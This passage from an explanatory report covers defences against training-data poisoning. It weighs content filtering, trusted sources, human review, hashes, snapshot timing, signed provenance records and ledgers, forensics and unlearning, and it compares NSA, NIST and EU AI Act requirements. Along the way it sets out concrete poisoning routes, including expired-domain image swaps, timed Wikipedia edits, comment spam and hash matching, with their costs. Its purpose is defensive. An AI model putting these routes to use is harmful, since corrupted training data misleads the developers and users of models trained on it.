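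Strict filters don't reliably remove what they are meant to, either. Birhane and colleagues found misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION-400M in 2021, although its makers had filtered the dataset. For text, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that a high percentage of the sentences it classified as harmful remained after filtering for quality. The paper also counts the mentions of named people, places and organizations that each filter removes. A developer would need this kind of measurement to see which groups were losing their clean data.

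The conflict is sharpest in languages with little text. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, states that the strictness of filtering matters especially in Korean because so much less data is available than in English. Fewer than 10% of the documents in the German snapshot described above survived all the steps. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to saturate the web more easily in a smaller language, and heavy filtering would leave even less text to compete with the attackers' own.

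Developers can reduce the conflict by ranking pages within topics. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked each page only against others in its topic, so a topic with generally poor writing still keeps its best pages. This doesn't help a small group within a topic. For example, food pages written in a dialect spoken by a few thousand people could still fall into the bottom 40% for that topic.

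### Trusted sources, limits and human review

A developer can also choose sources instead of filtering pages. *The German Commons* (2025) is a corpus of openly licensed German text from sources such as Wikipedia. Filtering kept 99.7% of the Wikipedia articles, because an encyclopedia contains few of the defects that filters detect. A false statement in a trusted source will therefore almost certainly stay, so the developer depends on the source's own editors. The corpus also holds only 154 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. Rare topics may have very few clean documents in a collection of that size, though an attacker also has fewer ways to add poisoned ones.

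A less drastic option is to exclude the parts of a page that strangers can write. *RefinedGAW* leaves out reader comments during text extraction, which would block the comment attack wherever the software recognizes comments correctly. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately, or giving less weight to pages that accept them without an account. Excluding comments also removes useful discussion, which for some hobbies and technical problems may be most of what exists.

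Limits on how much one domain may contribute would hinder anyone who publishes in bulk. The Pravda network published roughly 19,000 articles per known site in 2024, so a limit of 1,000 pages per domain would leave about 5% of them. But the limit wouldn't affect comments scattered over thousands of sites, and it would catch few of the copies through which most Chinese state text reached CulturaX. It could also make rare subjects easier to poison. If a single archive supplies 5,000 clean pages on a subject, the limit would remove 4,000 of them, and an attacker would need only a fifth as many pages to outnumber the archive's. The steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for web pages include no such limit.

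Human review is the only one of these measures that checks whether a text is true, and it can be quite reliable. The three researchers who looked for faults in Poison Fountain's output reached an agreement of 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, so automatic checking may already work better than these scores suggest.

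People cannot read enough documents to check every topic. At two minutes a document, one person would need about 32 hours for a topic with 970 documents. A developer could do this for a hundred sensitive topics, such as vaccines or elections, but not for ten million topics. For the Olmo 3 team's collection of academic PDFs, annotators helped decide which types of document should not be public, and language models then applied those decisions to over 150 million files. The aim was to protect personal information, but a developer could divide the work in the same way to find doubtful claims on sensitive topics.

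Outsiders can examine these choices only when a developer publishes them. The makers of the small German model did so in 2026, at least for one snapshot. But according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, operators of commercial crawlers don't disclose what they fetch or store. All four pipelines the team tested are public, so the survival rates could be much lower or higher in the systems that most people use.

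## Provenance: what records and integrity checks guarantee

Developers who can't read every page can still record where each file came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. These records are the data's provenance. A program can check them for billions of files because the check doesn't require judging a file's content. For the same reason, a false page with a complete and accurate record will pass.

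### Comparing a file with its hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. Carlini and colleagues recommend one called SHA-256, whose codes are 256 bits long. When the maintainer of an image dataset first collects image $x_i$, the maintainer computes its hash $h_i=H(x_i)$ and publishes it next to the web address. Later, a user downloads whatever the address now serves, $x_i'$, and discards it unless

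$$H(x_i')=h_i$$

As a toy example, take an image with only four pixels, whose brightness values are 200, 120, 45 and 90. Let the hash be the sum of these values, each multiplied by its position:

$$1\times200+2\times120+3\times45+4\times90=935$$

The maintainer publishes 935 as the image's checksum. If a new owner of the domain then serves an image with the values 30, 60, 220 and 150, multiplying each value by its position and adding the results gives 1,410, so the user's program discards the file.

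A simple sum would not stop a real attacker, who could easily design another image with the same result. The values 10, 250, 35 and 80, for example, also give 935. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a given hash, and an unrelated file would match by chance about once in $10^{77}$ attempts.

A hash can detect changes only in the data it was computed from. The three LAION-5B collections once came with hashes of each web address and caption, which couldn't reveal that an image had changed. A hash also can't detect changes made before it was computed. Nobody saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so its present hashes presumably come from a later download, and they would match any image that an attacker had substituted before then.

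### The cost of an exact match

Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images. In the toy example, re-encoding might change the second pixel from 120 to 121. No viewer would notice, but the sum would become 937, and the image would fail the check just as a malicious replacement would.

Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on CC-3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A user who enforced the check would keep a third of the original dataset and discard 1.8 million available images. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 of the images, so the check would discard nearly 700 changed images for each one that attacker could replace.

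The loss could also leave a group more exposed to other poison. A false image passes the check if an attacker already owned the website when the maintainer visited it and has left the image unchanged since. If all such poison passes and the group's clean images pass at the average rate for CC-3M, enforcing the check multiplies the poisoning ratio by $2.9/1.1$, or about 2.6.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep most of the harmless images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful defence.

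The next table shows which datasets had hashes when they wrote.

| Dataset | Hashes of the images | Whether download programs check them |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three LAION-5B collections | SHA-256, added after the team's warning | Optional in img2dataset |
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic, already present | One of six popular programs, by default |
| PubFig | Cryptographic, already present | One of six popular programs, in a separate step |
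| COYO-700M | Perceptual only | Would not stop a deliberate match |
| VGG Face | None | No |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all published after the warning | None | No |

FaceScrub and PubFig show that publishing hashes isn't enough. Their maintainers offered no official download program, and most third-party programs ignore the hashes.

### Random order and delay

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the false edit is already on the page when the snapshot software copies it. Carlini and colleagues instead propose two changes to snapshot timing.

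The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will reach a particular one. If moderators take an average time $\Delta$ to correct a false edit, and the snapshot runs from $t_0$ to $t_n$, the share of articles protected from an edit at a random time is

$$1-\frac{\Delta}{t_n-t_0}$$

For the English Wikipedia, $\Delta$ is about 2.5 hours. Over a 24-hour snapshot, random order would protect about 90% of articles.

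Random order wouldn't necessarily help the attacker, even though the remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% of well-timed edits that the team expects to succeed under the present system. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, which counts an edit as too late whenever it might have been. The 10% comes from a simple average, which a few very slow corrections probably raise a great deal, since moderators undo half of false edits within five minutes. We therefore can't use the two figures to measure how much the change would achieve.

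Random order works less well for the smaller editions of Wikipedia, whose snapshots take less time. If a snapshot took five hours and corrections still took 2.5 hours, random order would protect only half of the articles. The maintainers would have to slow the copying down.

The other proposal is to copy each article, hold the copy, and then apply any corrections moderators make in the meantime. Only corrections from trusted moderators would count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism corrected from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot.

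Both figures are averages over all articles, and an attacker can choose the article. A one-day delay achieves almost nothing on an obscure page that nobody reads for a month. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers may use many accounts to restore an edit after it is removed.

There is no sign that Wikipedia has adopted either measure. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, still describes the snapshots as vulnerable and recommends both changes. However, it relies on Carlini and colleagues' earlier analysis, so it is weak evidence of what Wikipedia has done since.

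### Web pages without a trusted original

Neither defence is easy to apply to a corpus like Olmo 3's. A developer can use a hash to confirm that a downloaded file is identical to the one Common Crawl published, but Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version of each web page to check its own copy against. Nobody moderates the whole web. Honest owners may also rewrite a page completely, so a large change isn't suspicious in itself.

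Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a piece of data only if it appears on many different websites, and the NSA recommends the same for web-crawled datasets. If the rule required five independent sites, an attacker would need to control five.

This rule would probably work best for common subjects. A true statement about a rare plant may appear on only one botanist's website, and the rule would discard it. The rule would also let through widely copied propaganda. Most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX came from copies on other websites. A developer would need to tell independent agreement from copying, which is difficult when the copies use different wording.

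### Signatures, ledgers and lineage

A user who checks a file against its hash must also trust the list of hashes, since an intruder who altered the file could alter its hash too. To address this, the maintainer lists every file with its hash, source and collection date in a manifest, and digitally signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the manifest.

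Hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of all 9.7 billion of Olmo 3's filtered web documents would fill about 310 gigabytes. Keeping track of changes is harder, because once a developer extracts the text from a page and cuts repeated passages, the resulting document no longer matches the hash of the page.

The NSA's guidance therefore asks for a record of every step. The person who revises data should sign the revision, and a permanent change, such as cropping an image, should create a new entry without erasing the old one. The entries belong in an append-only ledger, which a developer can build by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

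$$e_i=H(e_{i-1}\,\Vert\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $e_{i-1}$ is the hash of the previous entry, and $\Vert$ joins the two. Changing an old record would change every hash after it. The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If verification fails, the guidance is to abort the run and audit the whole database.

Someone who controls the ledger could still rewrite it from the beginning, unless an outsider has kept a recent hash. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs to guard against this, like those that record websites' security certificates. A log would also expose a maintainer or intruder who gave different users different lists. The researchers suggest similar logs for download programs.

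Lineage is the part of the record that shows which datasets a dataset came from. For example, LAION-Aesthetics came from LAION-2B-en. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) reports an audit of this kind of information for post-training data. Legal and AI experts traced the sources, licences and conditions of use of the 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections. A developer who downloads one of these collections gets data from 42 datasets on average.

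The initiative also built a program that summarises these annotations in a Data Provenance Card, so developers don't have to gather the information again. The initiative is mainly concerned with licensing and attribution. A correct licence doesn't make a dataset accurate, but an auditor who finds poison in a collection needs the same lineage to work out which of the 42 datasets it came from. Experts annotated the 1,858 datasets partly by hand, which wouldn't be possible for the individual web pages in a pretraining corpus.

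Content credentials, whose technical standard is developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach provenance to individual media files. According to NSA guidance, an image's creator can attach signed information about its origin, later edits and the tools used. In principle, a website that resized an image could add a signed record of the change. This would let a user keep a file that fails a plain hash check, but the user would have to trust the website's signature.

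An image's credentials do not protect its caption, so the cat pictures that Shan and colleagues labelled as dogs could have carried valid credentials.

### Origin and integrity without truth

According to the guidance, this metadata alone can't establish whether content is "true". The same applies to hashes, signatures and ledgers. The table shows how well each kind of record would guard against the routes by which poison can enter a dataset, assuming everyone keeps and checks the records.

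| How the poison gets in | Hash check | Delay before a snapshot | Signed record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new owner changes an image on an expired domain | Stops it if the hash is older than the change | No effect | Dates the download |
| Someone makes a false edit that moderators soon notice | No effect | Usually stops it | Can identify the account |
| Someone makes a false edit that nobody notices | No effect | No effect | Can identify the account |
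| An intruder alters a copy of a finished dataset | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Someone publishes a false page before the crawler's first visit | No effect | No effect | Identifies the site and date |
| A contractor writes false training examples | No effect | No effect | Identifies the contractor |

Pages with false content are probably the most important case for a language model trained on crawled text. A hash of such a page guarantees that every developer receives the same text, including its false claims. If an attacker has published under their own domain from the start, as the Pravda network has, the information about the material's origin is accurate. Excluding the material then depends on someone's judgement about the source, as when TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites.

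### After someone finds the poison

Provenance is more useful once an auditor knows that something is wrong. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that starts with an attack detected in a deployed model and works back to the malicious training examples. A record of origin can then connect those examples to others with the same origin.

Suppose an auditor traces a false answer to five pages, all from websites with the same owner. The auditor can use provenance records to look up every other document from those sites, which makes automatic detection much more practical. Suppose this narrows the search to 10,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned. A detector that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 98 clean ones, which one person could read in a day or two. The same detector would wrongly flag millions of clean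 documents in a whole corpus.

Removing the poison from derived datasets is harder. Matching hashes will find exact copies, and lineage records will show which smaller datasets drew on the corrupted one, but neither will find reworded copies. They will also miss text that a poisoned model wrote to train another model, unless the developer recorded which model wrote it. Domain names are too coarse when an attacker has posted false comments on respectable websites, because deleting everything from those sites would also remove the clean articles. The record would need to separate the comments from the pages around them.

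The developer must then decide which models to retrain. Suppose one team downloaded an image dataset in March, the attacker took over one of the domains hosting its images in June, and a second team downloaded the dataset in September. The dates show that only the second team's model could have learned from the attacker's images. If both teams kept hashes of their files, they could also confirm which images differed.

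NIST distinguishes two ways to remove data's influence from a trained model. It discusses them mainly for people who want their personal data removed, but they also apply to poisoned data. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, either from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model's parameters to cancel the data's influence, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

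Whether a checkpoint helps depends on when the poison entered. If 250 documents lie at random positions in the training data, the first one appears on average after

$$\frac{1}{250+1}\approx0.4\%$$

of the training. The last clean checkpoint would be so early that the developer might as well start again. But if the records show that the poison was only in the post-training data, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later, much shorter stages.

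In its guidance, the NSA also advises organizations that build on other companies' models to track the data behind each model they use, because poison in one model can affect every model derived from it.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The NSA's guidance is for organizations that use AI, particularly defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends that dataset maintainers publish hashes for all raw data, periodically download the data again to look for changes, and certify that, as far as they know, a new dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material. It also recommends that users check every hash on download and consider requiring formal certification from the suppliers of datasets and models.

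The certificates that users request would cover only "known compromised data", so a supplier who had never looked for poison in rare topics could sign one honestly. The guidance also asks suppliers for evidence that their filtering works. That evidence would be more informative if it included results for individual groups.

The guidance is unusually strict about web-crawled data, advising organizations that can't properly check such datasets not to use them until better trust infrastructure exists. But it acknowledges that nobody can currently prescribe precise methods for filtering the data of large general-purpose models, and calls such filtering a best-effort task.

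Some of its other advice fits subpopulation attacks poorly. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but this works against a subpopulation attack only if the new data covers the attacked group or closely related ones. It also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from changes in its inputs, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attack. However, a subpopulation attack may barely change the overall score.

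NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which the agency calls voluntary guidance, cites Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility result on subpopulation poisoning. It suggests several ways to reduce the risk, including access controls, checks on the data, and mechanisms that attest to a dataset's provenance and integrity. For datasets collected from the web, it describes comparing downloads with published hashes as a basic integrity check. It says detecting poison within a large corpus may be very difficult, and it also advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and design applications so that a corrupted output does less harm.

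### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires some disclosure about web-scraped data. All providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they trained on (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum standard for the summary.

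The European Commission's mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data requires a provider to identify large datasets individually, say how its crawlers worked and when they collected the data, and list the top 10% of the domain names it used. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5%, or 1,000 domains (Mondaq, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

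The Commission's stated aims are transparency and helping people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The list could also help outsiders notice a very large propaganda site. If an attacker put a few hundred documents on small websites, those sites would probably not be listed. Nor can anyone use a domain name to check whether a particular page has changed.

The EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, which include some hiring tools and medical devices. *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It does not specify which measures are appropriate, and does not itself require hashes or signed records.

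These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

| Document | Status | What it asks about web-scraped data |
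|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Voluntary | Check the data or don't use it |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Publish and verify hashes where possible |
| AI Act, training-content summary | Binding since August 2025 | Disclose the main domains, crawler details and dates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Take appropriate measures against poisoning if the data trains a high-risk system |

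*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which sets separate requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk. But Article 15's explicit duty to act against data poisoning applies to a web-scraped corpus only when it is used to develop a high-risk system. The duty falls on the system's developers, not on the owners of the web pages or the maintainers of the corpus.

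A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model will therefore have to consider whether that model's training data was poisoned. The public summary will list the largest sources, but the company will still have to test the tool on each group of applicants, because no list of sources can show whether the model treats each group correctly.
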